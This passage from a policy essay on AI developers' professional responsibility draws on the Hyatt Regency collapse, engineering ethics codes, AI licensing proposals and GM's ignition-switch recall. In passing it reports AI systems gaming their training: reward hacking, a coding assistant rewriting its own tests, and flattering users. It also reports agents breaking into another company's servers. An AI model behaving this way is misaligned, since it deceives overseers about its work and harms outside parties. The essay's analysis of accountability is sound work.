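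NASA's margins were also less reliable than they looked. The nozzle ring lost nearly twice as much material as the predicted maximum, and the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Rogers Commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should have made him doubt the same kind of analysis for the other joints. Mulloy answered that a weak leak test explained the nozzle failure. A precise number can make a waiver look like sound engineering even after the theory behind it has failed. An AI company that set a maximum rate of reward hacking could make the same mistake.

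For now, an independent authority would do better to control conditions that people can check, such as whether a grader can read the model's reasoning or a test environment can reach the internet. A training-run lead who wanted an exception would have to persuade someone who was not responsible for the schedule. The authority would need to be available throughout the run, because training has no single launch day when everyone meets to decide. But a training run is easier to interrupt than a spaceflight. A company can usually pause it, investigate and resume from a saved copy of the model, so the company has less excuse than NASA had for demanding proof of danger before stopping.

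## The Hyatt Regency collapse: the licensed engineer and the professional code

On the night before Challenger's launch, a senior manager at Thiokol could tell the head of engineering to put on his management hat because the company employed him as both an engineer and a manager. A professional licence is supposed to prevent this, because it comes with duties to the public that no employer can waive. After two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, in 1981, the state's licensing board revoked the licences of two engineers. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision.

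### One rod became two

On the evening of 17 July 1981, when the Hyatt Regency had been open for about a year, two of the three walkways across its atrium fell to the floor. All three hung from the roof on steel rods, and the two that fell were the fourth-floor walkway and the second-floor one directly below it. Between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186.

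The mayor asked the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, to find the cause. Its *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) traced the collapse to the connections between the rods and the steel beams under the fourth-floor walkway. In the original drawings, six continuous rods ran from the roof down through both walkways. Each walkway rested on its own set of nuts, so those nuts had to carry only that walkway, even though the rods carried both.

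During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. The first ran from the roof to the upper walkway, and the second hung from the upper walkway's beams and held the lower walkway. The rods from the roof carried the same total weight as before, but the connections on the upper walkway's beams now had to carry the weight of both walkways.

The table gives the figures for one of those connections. The building code required a connection to hold considerably more than the load in the design, so the Bureau multiplied that load by 1.67, the lowest safety factor that could apply. It estimated the connection's actual strength by testing replicas and steel from the wreckage.

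| One fourth-floor connection | One continuous rod (original drawings) | Two rods (as built) |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20,300 lb | 40,700 lb |
| Strength expected under the code | 33,900 lb | 68,000 lb |
| Estimated real strength | 20,500 lb | 18,600 lb |
| Real strength as a share of expected | 60% | 27% |

The original design therefore already broke the code, although the Bureau concluded that it would have held the load on the evening of the collapse. The version that Kansas City got could barely hold itself up. At the most heavily loaded connection, the weight of the walkways came to about 18,900 pounds, and the people on them added at most 2,500. (The court's opinion gives the final capacity as 31 per cent of the code's requirement, but in the Bureau's report that figure is the load at the time of the collapse, 21,400 pounds, as a share of 68,000.)

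It took laboratory tests to work out how strong the connection was, but an engineer could have drawn a sketch and seen that the load on it had doubled.

### Who approved the change

Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural engineering firm G.C.E. International, ran the work day to day. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, was the engineer of record, meaning the licensed engineer who puts his personal seal on the structural plans and is responsible for them. Havens Steel fabricated the steelwork.

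Hoke (2007), general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), recounts Gillum's version of events, in which Havens found the long rods impractical and telephoned to ask for the change. Duncan agreed, expecting a written request that never came. Havens then became too busy to finish its detailed drawings and passed them to an outside firm. That firm did no calculations, assuming somebody had already designed the connection. The drawings went back to G.C.E. with a request for quick approval. A technician checked them without calculating the strength of the connections, and Duncan made spot checks.

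Nobody had properly designed the connection. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to do it, but his drawings looked like a finished design and left out load figures from his preliminary sketches, so Havens reasonably concluded that Duncan had already done it. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped Havens's drawings as reviewed. This made it look as if the drawings had been checked three times, but none of the reviewers caught the problem.

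Duncan had more than one chance to notice the problem. The technician asked him about the change, and he answered that two rods were basically the same as one. As the court read the evidence, an architect also asked him whether the new arrangement was safe, and he said it was, without having done the necessary calculations.

Another chance came when poor workmanship caused the atrium roof to collapse during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. G.C.E. checked only the roof steel, but reported that it had checked the walkways too and found them "satisfactory". The Bureau also found a report in the architect's log for 30 October 1979 that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by a team inspecting the atrium's connections. The Bureau does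 not record what the comment was or whether anyone followed it up.

At NASA, managers overruled or diverted engineers who had given a warning. In the Hyatt case, the engineer with the authority to refuse the change never worked out that it was dangerous. He also seems to have had little to fear from refusing, beyond causing a delay and annoying the fabricator.

### What the seal meant

Missouri's licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and found both men guilty of gross negligence in a 442-page decision. The board then revoked their licences and the firm's certificate to practise.

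Gillum argued in his defence that he had relied on other people. He supervised about ten engineers with six or seven projects each, perhaps 60 or 70 in all, and could not oversee every detail. He and Duncan also argued that structural engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. Gillum added that he could not accept responsibility for the work of Havens's employees because he had no authority over them. The last argument is the most serious, because it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control.

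The court rejected all of these arguments. Under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed any of a project's plans became responsible for the whole engineering project, including documents that others drew up later. The engineer could avoid this only by attaching a signed and sealed statement disclaiming particular documents, which Gillum had not done. Such a statement would have shown the owner that nobody was taking responsibility for the connections. Judge Smith also held that custom could not override a statute. Gillum's lack of authority over Havens's staff mattered less than he claimed, because his firm had to review and approve their drawings and could have sent them back.

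The court called the duty non-delegable, meaning that Gillum could have someone else do the checking but remained responsible for making sure it was done. The commission faulted him because he neither reviewed a crucial drawing himself nor made sure that someone else had. A training-run lead with a similar duty could let a colleague review the graders, but would still be responsible if the colleague failed to do it.

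The commission defined gross negligence as conduct that shows "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". The court added that the care an engineer owes is proportional to the harm a bad design could do. Smith also held that the engineers were open to discipline "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred", because they had broken their duty by the time the defective design went into the building. This duty is clearly forward-looking, since an engineer can breach it without anyone being hurt.

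The board filed its complaint two and a half years after the collapse killed 114 people. If the walkways had held, probably no one would have reopened the drawings. The licence gave Gillum a reason to check the connections, but it did not require anyone else to confirm that he had.

ASCE, Gillum's professional society, treated him more gently than the state did. Its conduct committee voted to recommend expelling him, but its board suspended him for three years instead. The board found him "vicariously responsible" for the disaster but not guilty of gross negligence or unprofessional conduct. Hoke notes that the project's structural engineer was not a member, so the society could not suspend or expel him. Professional societies can judge technical work well, but their members may also sympathise with a colleague who did what many of them do. In a retrospective in *Legacy of the Kansas City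 Hyatt Tragedy* (2000), Gillum still treated it as a fundamental question whether an engineer can delegate responsibility for a design.

Missouri's licensing law also exempted a manufacturer's full-time employees when they did engineering on its products, and the court took this to cover Havens's staff. Partly for that reason, it would not let Gillum pass the duty to them, since they had no licences to lose. Any plan to license AI engineers would have to decide whether to similarly exempt people who train their own employer's models.

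### What the codes require before anything goes wrong

A licensing statute determines who answers for the work, and professional codes give more detail about what that person should do. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, last revised in July 2019, lists as its first rule that engineers "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Engineers must also act as faithful agents of their employers, but "paramount" means that safety comes first when the two conflict.

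If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Rodney Rocha's unsent e-mail about Columbia's wing would have been roughly this kind of notice. The rule may require an engineer to bypass the chain of command.

This duty could apply almost unchanged to someone training a model. Suppose a reward designer warns that a grader encourages the model to disable alarms, the training-run lead goes ahead anyway, and the company plans to use the model in hospitals. The designer would not need a published standard to see that the duty applies. But it covers only danger to life or property, and a designer would find it hard to show that a flattering chatbot, or an assistant that edits its own tests in a sealed environment, poses such a danger.

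It is also less clear whom the designer should notify. In Kansas City an engineer could have gone to the city office that approved building plans, but few places have an equivalent office that approves training runs. The NSPE code forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent unless the law or the code itself authorises or requires the disclosure. This exception helps an engineer accused of breaking the code, but it does not cancel a confidentiality agreement with an employer.

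The rules on competence would transfer too. Engineers may take on only work they are qualified to do, and may not sign plans that others prepared outside their direction and control. One engineer may seal an entire project if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical part have sealed it. A training run could work the same way, with the lead signing for the whole run and each environment's owner signing for that environment. At the Hyatt, such a rule would have required someone to sign for the connection itself, and looking for that person would have shown that there was no one.

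Other clauses depend on standards that already exist. Engineers may approve only documents that conform to "applicable standards", and if a client insists on plans that do not conform, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. The Hyatt connection could be tested against a definite standard, because the building code implied a strength of 68,000 pounds and the connection had less than a third of that. Nobody has published a comparable figure for how well a grader must resist tampering, so a reward designer could approve almost anything without breaking the rule. A company could write its own standards, for example that no grader may read a model's reasoning, but the employer could then change them, which a licence is supposed to protect against.

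The 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing professional society, addresses the problem of missing standards more directly. It calls for extraordinary care to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them often as the system changes in use, or should not deploy it. This comes closer than anything in the NSPE code to a duty to anticipate misalignment, because it applies even when the danger is unfamiliar.

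The clause does not define extraordinary care, however, and its second part covers systems in use, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. The separate *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, published by ACM and IEEE-CS, contains a relevant warning that without details, aspirations can become "high sounding but empty".

### An experiment on reading the code

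A code can also fail because nobody acts on it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, most of them over 40. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

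Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios by choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". The researchers drew many of the scenarios from dilemmas that programmers had posted online, such as those about reporting a problem, collecting users' data and being honest with customers. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an inspection.

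The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, among students or professionals. Because students might have skipped the text, the researchers repeated the analysis using only those who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the company's description. They still found no effect.

The Volkswagen scenario is the closest to misalignment, because the developer must decide whether to write software that behaves well only when tested. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have written it, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the real scandal afterwards would have written it, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known failures may influence developers more than principles do. This is plausible, but the study didn't randomize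 which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with.

The null result is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the scenario about reporting a problem, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not. A gap of that size would matter if it were real, but a study this small could easily fail to detect it. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, which may have had some of the same effect as the code. Participants were reporting what they would do, with no deadline or manager to worry about.

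Earlier research in other fields was mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite work by Susan Harrington (1996) on computer misuse by information systems staff, which found that codes had little effect and that people's tendency to deny responsibility had more. If the same is true of AI developers, a company might gain more by making it hard to say "that was somebody else's job" than by circulating a list of principles.

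### Sanction and custom

A defender of codes can reply that the experiment left out what makes them work. Doctors learn to be careful over years of training among colleagues who take the rules seriously, rather than by reading a page of principles once, and they know that a serious breach could end their careers.

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) develop this argument for AI in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*. They describe developers who discover that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing it would make the product perform worse. The developers tell their managers, who are indifferent and may threaten to replace them. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai say they generalised this example from many conversations at conferences, where developers commonly asked whether they should risk their jobs. Each developer would like the whole field to refuse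 such work, but anyone who refuses alone suffers for it and the company finds a replacement.

A binding professional code changes this calculation, because the replacement would be under the same code. Dennis Thompson rejected "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" as an excuse, and Strümke and colleagues want to make that claim false as well. They accept that the law must also regulate companies, and they argue that the voluntary guidelines AI companies publish do not give developers the power to refuse.

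The argument explains why McNamara's participants might have ignored a code when breaking it had no consequences. It also fits cases like Challenger, where managers pressured engineers who knew the danger. But it depends on nearly everyone being bound by the code. Strümke and colleagues write that doctors can refuse unethical work without fear of repercussions, which is probably too optimistic even for medicine.

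The Hyatt case is a harder test for the defenders of codes, because Missouri's engineers already had a professional culture and could lose their licences, as Gillum did. Under the ASCE code then in force, he could approve only documents that he had prepared or reviewed and that met accepted engineering standards. But by his account, the industry normally left steel connections to the fabricator, and a professional culture can pass on bad habits too. It took a court ruling, about six and a half years after the walkways fell, to establish that the custom was no defence.

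## The proposal to license AI engineers

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession like medicine. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so a reward designer who approves a carelessly designed grader usually risks losing a job at most. By contrast, Missouri could punish Jack Gillum, the engineer who sealed the Hyatt Regency's structural plans, because he held a licence.

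The proposal is mainly a response to incompetence and haste. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools for hospitals within months. Sharma cites a review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course that found none fit for clinical use. Licensing could address this kind of failure fairly well, because an examiner can test whether an engineer knows how to choose training data. Misalignment is harder to examine, and it often starts while a model is still an experiment.

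### Who would need a licence, and how to get one

Under Sharma's plan, anyone who builds AI products for sale would need a licence. American states normally license professions, but Sharma proposes that Congress create a single federal board. The board would first have to decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma assumes that training a model counts and that configuring one probably does, but leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the model would. The board could later create tiers of licence, much as nurse practitioners can now do work that only physicians once did.

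The proposal would exempt researchers. Sharma compares people who explore AI in research labs or open-source projects to physicians who study new treatments in a laboratory and so are not practising medicine. For misalignment, this exemption leaves a big gap. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype, so on a literal reading the people who trained and tested it would not have needed a licence, although those who trained GPT-4o to flatter its users would have, because it was a product. A board could, and probably should, close the gap by treating all training at a company that sells AI as professional practice, because a model acquires its tendencies before anyone decides to sell it.

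Candidates would take an accredited degree and then prove their competence to the board. Few AI degrees require courses in safety, security or ethics, and Sharma would make such courses compulsory.

The board and professional associations would write the technical and ethical standards. Sharma's example is the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, drafting its criteria, testing them in practice and taking public comments. Sharma finds existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison. But ChatGPT did not exist six years before the Hugging Face break-in, so an AI manual written at that pace would be out of date when it appeared. Sharma answers that incomplete standards would still be useful because they could prohibit the worst practices.

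Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which would investigate and send some cases to a hearing. Penalties would range from censure or retraining to the loss of the licence. Sharma admits that medical boards often lack the staff and money to enforce their rules. To avoid this, the government would fund the AI board properly, make its proceedings transparent, and perhaps give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

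The disciplinary board matters more than the courts for enforcing a duty to anticipate misalignment, because it could act on a breach even if no one was injured. The law professor Bryan Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that a negligence claim requires an actual injury, however reckless the conduct.

### Duties to strangers, and a reason to refuse

Licensed engineers would also owe a duty to people outside the company. American courts once let only a professional's clients sue for malpractice, but gradually allowed claims from certain other people whom the professional could have expected to harm. Sharma notes that professionals cannot remove this liability by contract. An engineer whose agents broke into another company's servers might therefore have to answer to that company as well as to their employer.

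In return, engineers would be judged by the standard of customary care, which courts apply to doctors. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury asks what a reasonable person would have done, and may conclude that a whole industry is careless. Under customary care, the jury asks only whether the professional departed from accepted practice in the field. Experts usually have to testify about what that practice is, and an approach followed by a respectable minority also counts. An engineer who followed accepted practice would have a good defence even if the model later did damage.

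Sharma argues that the same standard would help engineers resist their employers. A hospital cannot make a physician see twice as many patients a day if that would mean giving substandard care. Suppose accepted practice in AI development requires a second person to confirm that a grader cannot read the model's reasoning, and a training-run lead tells the designer to skip this check to save a day. A designer who obeyed would risk a malpractice claim. The company would probably be paying for the designer's insurance and could also be liable, so it would have a reason to withdraw the instruction.

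The designer would only have to point to the rule, without proving that this particular run was dangerous. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous. The rule would also bind anyone who replaced the designer.

This protection works only if accepted practice is careful. If every company skips the check, a designer who skips it is safe from a malpractice claim, and one who refuses to skip it has no rule to cite. The Hyatt engineers' appeal to custom failed, but it would have been much stronger under a customary-care standard.

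A licence might not even secure this standard. Architects and engineers are licensed, but Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) notes that courts have "deprofessionalized" them by second-guessing their experts and applying ordinary reasonable care.

### Choi's doubts about a professional standard

Sharma presents Choi as sceptical of a professional standard for AI engineers because the field is young and has few agreed practices. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, since licensing would force the field to mature. The history of medicine partly supports this. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons who dropped an instrument picked it up and kept operating. Licences, longer courses and common standards helped to change that.

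But Choi thinks customary care suits fields where experts disagree, because a jury then has no single standard of reasonable conduct to apply. In Choi's view, it belongs in work that depends on judgement rather than exact science, sometimes goes badly even when done competently, and is essential to society. Even careful doctors lose patients, and without this standard juries might blame them so often that people stopped practising medicine.

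Choi thinks AI engineering at least partly meets the first two conditions. Engineers make many of their initial choices by trial and error, and even competent work will cause some harm. But Choi doubts that AI is essential yet, and compares it to early aviation. In 1938 an influential summary of American law classed flying as ultrahazardous because aircraft were hard to control, crashes were serious, and few people depended on air travel. Operators had to pay for the damage whether or not they had been careless. Choi favours the same strict liability for AI in the short term.

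Choi also expects AI work may become uniform enough for juries to apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care. Developers can test a finished model on data they set aside and measure how often it is right, which is more orderly than hunting for bugs in ordinary software.

The comparison with aviation is dated now that so many people use ChatGPT, although they may not depend on it. The point about testing holds for a model that labels X-rays but is much weaker for misalignment, because a coding assistant that rewrites its tests gets a perfect score on them. Choi acknowledges that the new material generative models produce is far harder to validate. Experts will therefore probably disagree about misalignment for some time, which by Choi's own reasoning favours a professional standard.

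Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether licences matter to the courts. Sharma says courts will not apply customary care without a compulsory licence, while Choi says a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient. The history of software gives Sharma some support. Knight and Leveson (2002) report in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that courts had consistently rejected malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession.

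Sharma's claim that a board can speed up agreement seems right for procedures, such as who must review a grader and what record to keep. It is less convincing for questions like how much cheating in training is safe, because nobody knows the answer.

### Texas, the ACM and an examination that few people took

Software engineers have argued about licensing since the 1990s. The case for it was much like Sharma's. Parnas (2002) pointed out in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in products such as aircraft and medical devices. Supporters of licensing argued that the reasons for licensing other engineers therefore applied to the people who wrote the software.

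Texas has reserved the professional title "engineer" for licence-holders since 1937, and in June 1998 its engineering board voted to license software engineers. Applicants could skip the examinations if they had at least 12 or 16 years of work experience, depending on their degree. Bagert, who had advised the board, reports in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002) that the state had 44 licensed software engineers by May 2002. They worked at companies such as IBM, Motorola and Lockheed Martin.

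The Texas board had asked two computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, to help design an examination. The ACM's council decided in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the societies' joint committee because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

The ACM opposed licensing software engineers partly because they would have had to join the existing system for professional engineers, whose first examination covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Its other reason applies more directly to AI. The ACM thought the public would take a licence as a promise that its holder could consistently produce dependable software, and that nobody yet knew enough to make that promise. People might similarly take an AI engineer's licence as a promise that the engineer's models would behave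 as intended.

Knight and Leveson chaired an ACM task force that unanimously opposed licensing people who work on safety-critical software. They found no agreed body of knowledge to base an examination on. They also expected that the pass mark would have to be too low to do much for safety, because employers needed too many programmers to accept a test that kept large numbers out.

NCEES, the national council that sets engineering examinations for the states, agreed to develop a software engineering examination after ten state boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. Laplante, who chaired the committee that wrote the examination, reports in *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* (2014) that twelve people took it in April 2013 and six passed. NCEES counted 81 candidates over the first five sittings, an average of about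 16 per sitting. Nineteen people registered for April 2018, and NCEES ended the examination after one more sitting, in April 2019.

These low numbers are surprising because, according to Laplante, 40 states already required licences for certain software engineers. But he expected the requirement to cover very few people. He also suspected that the general engineering examination, which candidates had to pass first, was keeping numbers down.

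So few engineers had licences that nobody could have found out whether licensing improves software. The low turnout does show that people won't study for a difficult examination if their employers don't ask for it. Software engineers in Britain could earn chartered status, but few did because employers seldom asked for it, and employers seldom asked because few people had it. A compulsory licence would avoid this problem, as long as the law did not exempt most of the people it was meant to cover.

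### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers do not need a licence, because the law has an industrial exemption for those who work on their own employer's products. Nearly every state had some version of this exemption when Knight and Leveson examined it in 2001. Civil engineering was the most heavily licensed branch, with about 40 per cent of its engineers holding a licence, compared with 10 per cent in electrical engineering.

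The exemption makes some sense. A city that hires an engineer to design a bridge has to rely on that person's competence, so the city needs some assurance that the engineer is competent. Someone who buys a washing machine deals with the manufacturer and never meets its engineers.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 6747* exempts employees of manufacturers, "research and development" corporations and other industrial companies from the state's engineering licensing rules, except those on civil engineering, when they work on their company's own products, systems or services. It counts consultants and contract workers as employees.

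OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. If California added AI engineering to its current law and kept this exemption, nearly everyone who works on the most capable models would be exempt. Reward designers and training-run leads at the two companies would not need licences, and neither would contractors who wrote graders for them. A freelance engineer who built a small model for a local charity might need one.

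Congress could leave the exemption out of a federal law, but AI companies would have good reason to lobby to include it. They could argue that they are already liable for their products, which is true but does not help an engineer who wants to refuse an instruction. There is some precedent for narrowing the exemption. Laplante reports that a group convened by NCEES recommended that states reduce the number of exemptions they allow.

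### What an examination could test

An exam on misalignment could already draw on known failures. Examiners could give candidates a small training environment with hidden faults, such as a test file that the model can edit, a grader that can read the model's reasoning, and a task with no solution. Candidates would have to find the faults and say which ones justify stopping the run. Marking could be fairly objective, which matters because candidates have brought legal challenges over subjective marks, after which NCEES switched to multiple-choice questions.

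Keeping the questions current would be harder. Knight and Leveson say that licensing examinations are usually updated every three years. On that schedule, an examination written in early 2024 would have stayed in use until early 2027. It would probably have had no question on penalising a model's written reasoning, because OpenAI didn't publish its warning about that until 2025.

Lack of competence was also not the main problem in some of the recent failures. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June 2026 may have been excellent security engineers, but they needed to know what the test permitted, which a licensing exam could not have covered.

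### Whose signature, and for whose work

Several hundred people may contribute to a frontier model, which makes it hard to decide who would need a licence. Knight and Leveson raised the same problem for software, asking whether a licensing law would cover designers, testers, project managers and even people who use spreadsheets. In construction, only the person who authorises the plans needs a licence, however many others worked on them.

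Sharma takes a similar approach to responsibility, citing the Hyatt case. Whoever gives final approval would answer for the whole product, from the choice of data to red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). This would have suited the GPT-4o update, where each change looked harmless alone and only someone responsible for the combination was likely to check it.

Licensing could also give engineers the power to block a training run or a model release, if the law required a licensed engineer's signature before either could go ahead. The reward designers and testers in the earlier cases could only warn. But the company would still choose who signs. If one engineer refused, an executive could look for another licensed engineer who would sign, unless the law required the company to record the refusal and respond to it.

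It is unclear whether alignment researchers would count as engineers. Some train models and clearly would. Others only advise the training team, and Sharma exempts research and leaves testing to the board. If they needed no licence, the people who look hardest for misalignment would have no professional rule to cite when a manager ignored them. If they needed one, companies might lose good researchers from mathematics or philosophy who had no accredited engineering degree. A separate tier of licence might solve this by giving researchers a duty to report what they find without making them sign for the model.

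AI agents make signing even harder. They already do some of the engineering, and an agent has no livelihood to lose if a board revokes its licence. A human would have to answer for its work, but the NSPE code requires engineers to sign only work done under their direction and control, and it is debatable whether an agent's overnight work qualifies.

Suppose an agent writes 200 graders overnight, 20 of them with a loophole, and a licensed designer reads five at random before signing for them all. The chance that all five are sound is about 59 per cent. The designer could insist on more time or automated checks, and a licence would strengthen that demand. But if engineers across the industry routinely signed graders they had not read, that would become accepted practice, and a standard of customary care would protect the engineers who followed it.

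### Protectionism and moving abroad

Professions sometimes use licensing to keep out competitors. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and Sharma accepts that some of the requirements are hard to defend. Cosmetologists, for instance, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. To stop AI engineers from using licensing to keep out competitors, Sharma suggests that at least half of the engineers on the board be non-practising, that the board also include members of the public, and that the government enforce competition law against it.

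The greater danger to the independence of an AI licensing board may come from employers. Only a few companies train frontier models, so most of the practising engineers on the board would work for them and would set the standard for their own colleagues. Engineers who had left the industry would be more independent, but their knowledge would soon be out of date.

Sharma hopes that licences would weaken the large companies, because engineers could take their credentials elsewhere and start rival firms. This is plausible for small products, but a frontier model also needs an enormous amount of computing power, which licensed engineers would still have to pay for.

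Companies might also move work abroad. Choi notes that a licence that shrinks the pool of workers raises worries about global competition, and suggests making admission easier for people already in the field. In Texas, opponents predicted that licensing would drive companies away, and Bagert knew of no evidence that it had. But few people in Texas needed the licence, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a strict one.

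Congress could require a licensed engineer's approval for any model sold in the United States, wherever the company trained it. This rule would apply to foreign developers and remove much of the incentive for companies to leave the country. It would not cover a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally, which could still break into American servers.

### Oaths and bills in 2026

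An oath still has supporters. In June 2026, Joe Thompson called for technology to have its own version of the Hippocratic oath in *It's time tech professionals had a standard to adhere to*. That October, Gosier reported a Fordham law professor's case for an ethics code that would help developers resist pressure to put profit first, in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*. An oath is much easier to introduce than a licence, but without a board to enforce it, it would depend on the good intentions of those who took it. In the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, reading a code of ethics made no measurable difference to developers' choices.

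The main proposals in Congress in 2026 have focused on companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), the CHATBOT Act would address professional licences only by stopping companies from offering chatbots that imply they hold a licence for certain professions.

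The proposal closest to Sharma's would license auditors rather than the engineers who train the models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a plan in which a federal centre would license independent organisations to audit frontier developers and look for critical safety incidents. An auditor that could lose its licence would have a reason to be thorough, and would not depend on the developer for permission to work. The developer would have to report any hazard the auditor found, and would pay $1 million for each violation.

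## General Motors' ignition switch: responsibility shared by committees

A licence makes one named person answer for a piece of work, as Jack Gillum had to answer for the Hyatt Regency's steel. At General Motors (GM), such a person was hard to find. For about a decade, GM's staff knew that some of its small cars could switch off while moving, and they passed the problem from one committee to another. After GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, its board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, quote the central finding of his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), delivered that May: "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility."

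That sentence could serve as a case against letting a group hold a duty at all, as the collective-duty model does.

### A key that turned too easily

The ignition switch in cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion turned so easily that a driver's knee, a pothole or a heavy key ring could move the key from Run to Accessory. The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbags also stopped working, so the faulty switch could cause a crash and leave the driver unprotected in it.

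One engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved the switch in 2002 although he knew it fell well below GM's specification. In 2006 he approved a stiffer version but kept the old part number. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, explains how the unchanged number misled GM's investigators for years. They thought every car had the same switch, and could not understand why the accident data changed so sharply with the 2008 models.

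### Stalling as a matter of convenience

GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the time the Cobalt went into production. They treated them as a matter of "customer convenience" rather than safety, because they thought a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. The engineers who investigated in 2004 and 2005 also did not know that turning the key to Accessory disabled the airbags.

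This label made cost a factor in deciding whether to fix the fault. GM's staff told Valukas that cost should not matter once they had identified a safety problem. Fixing an inconvenience, however, had to be worth the expense, and the Cobalt's engineers rejected several remedies because there was "no acceptable business case". The label also directly reduced the urgency of the work, according to a passage of the report quoted in MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

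Two committees considered remedies in early 2005. One of them, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, included engineers from many of the car's systems to catch faults in one part that affected another. It was the right group to recognize that the switch could affect the airbags. But Valukas found that neither of the two "Best Solutions" in the presentation it received on 1 March improved the switch.

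By May the engineers planned to introduce a plug for the head of the key, then a redesigned key, and eventually a stronger switch. The redesigned key did not arrive until 2009, partly because of a dispute with the supplier. The committees never followed through on the stronger switch, and when DeGiorgio changed the switch in 2006 he apparently told nobody investigating the Cobalt. GM sent its dealers a bulletin in December 2005. A draft said the cars could "stall", but GM left the word out of the final version. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that staff habitually avoided words that might attract regulators' attention.

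At least one employee saw the danger in October 2005. She was driving a new Chevrolet Impala home when it hit a bump and stalled at 45 miles per hour, forcing the car behind to swerve around her. She wrote to colleagues that this was a serious safety problem and that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled that model in June 2014, two days before the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016).

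GM as a whole is unlikely to have thought stalling was harmless. At the same hearing, Representative Diana DeGette pointed out that in June 2004 GM had recalled about 15,000 other vehicles because they might stall. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Valukas that he had been wrong to believe the engineers and managers who said they had not seen the connection with safety. Valukas replied that his job had been to find the facts, and that judging people was up to the board.

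### The airbag investigation

In March 2007, staff from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, asked GM why airbags were failing to deploy in Cobalts and Ions. GM's product investigators, whose job was to find the causes of such faults, declined to take it up. Another group then assigned one of its investigators to keep a chart of the crashes. Valukas told the House committee that nothing else happened for the next two years.

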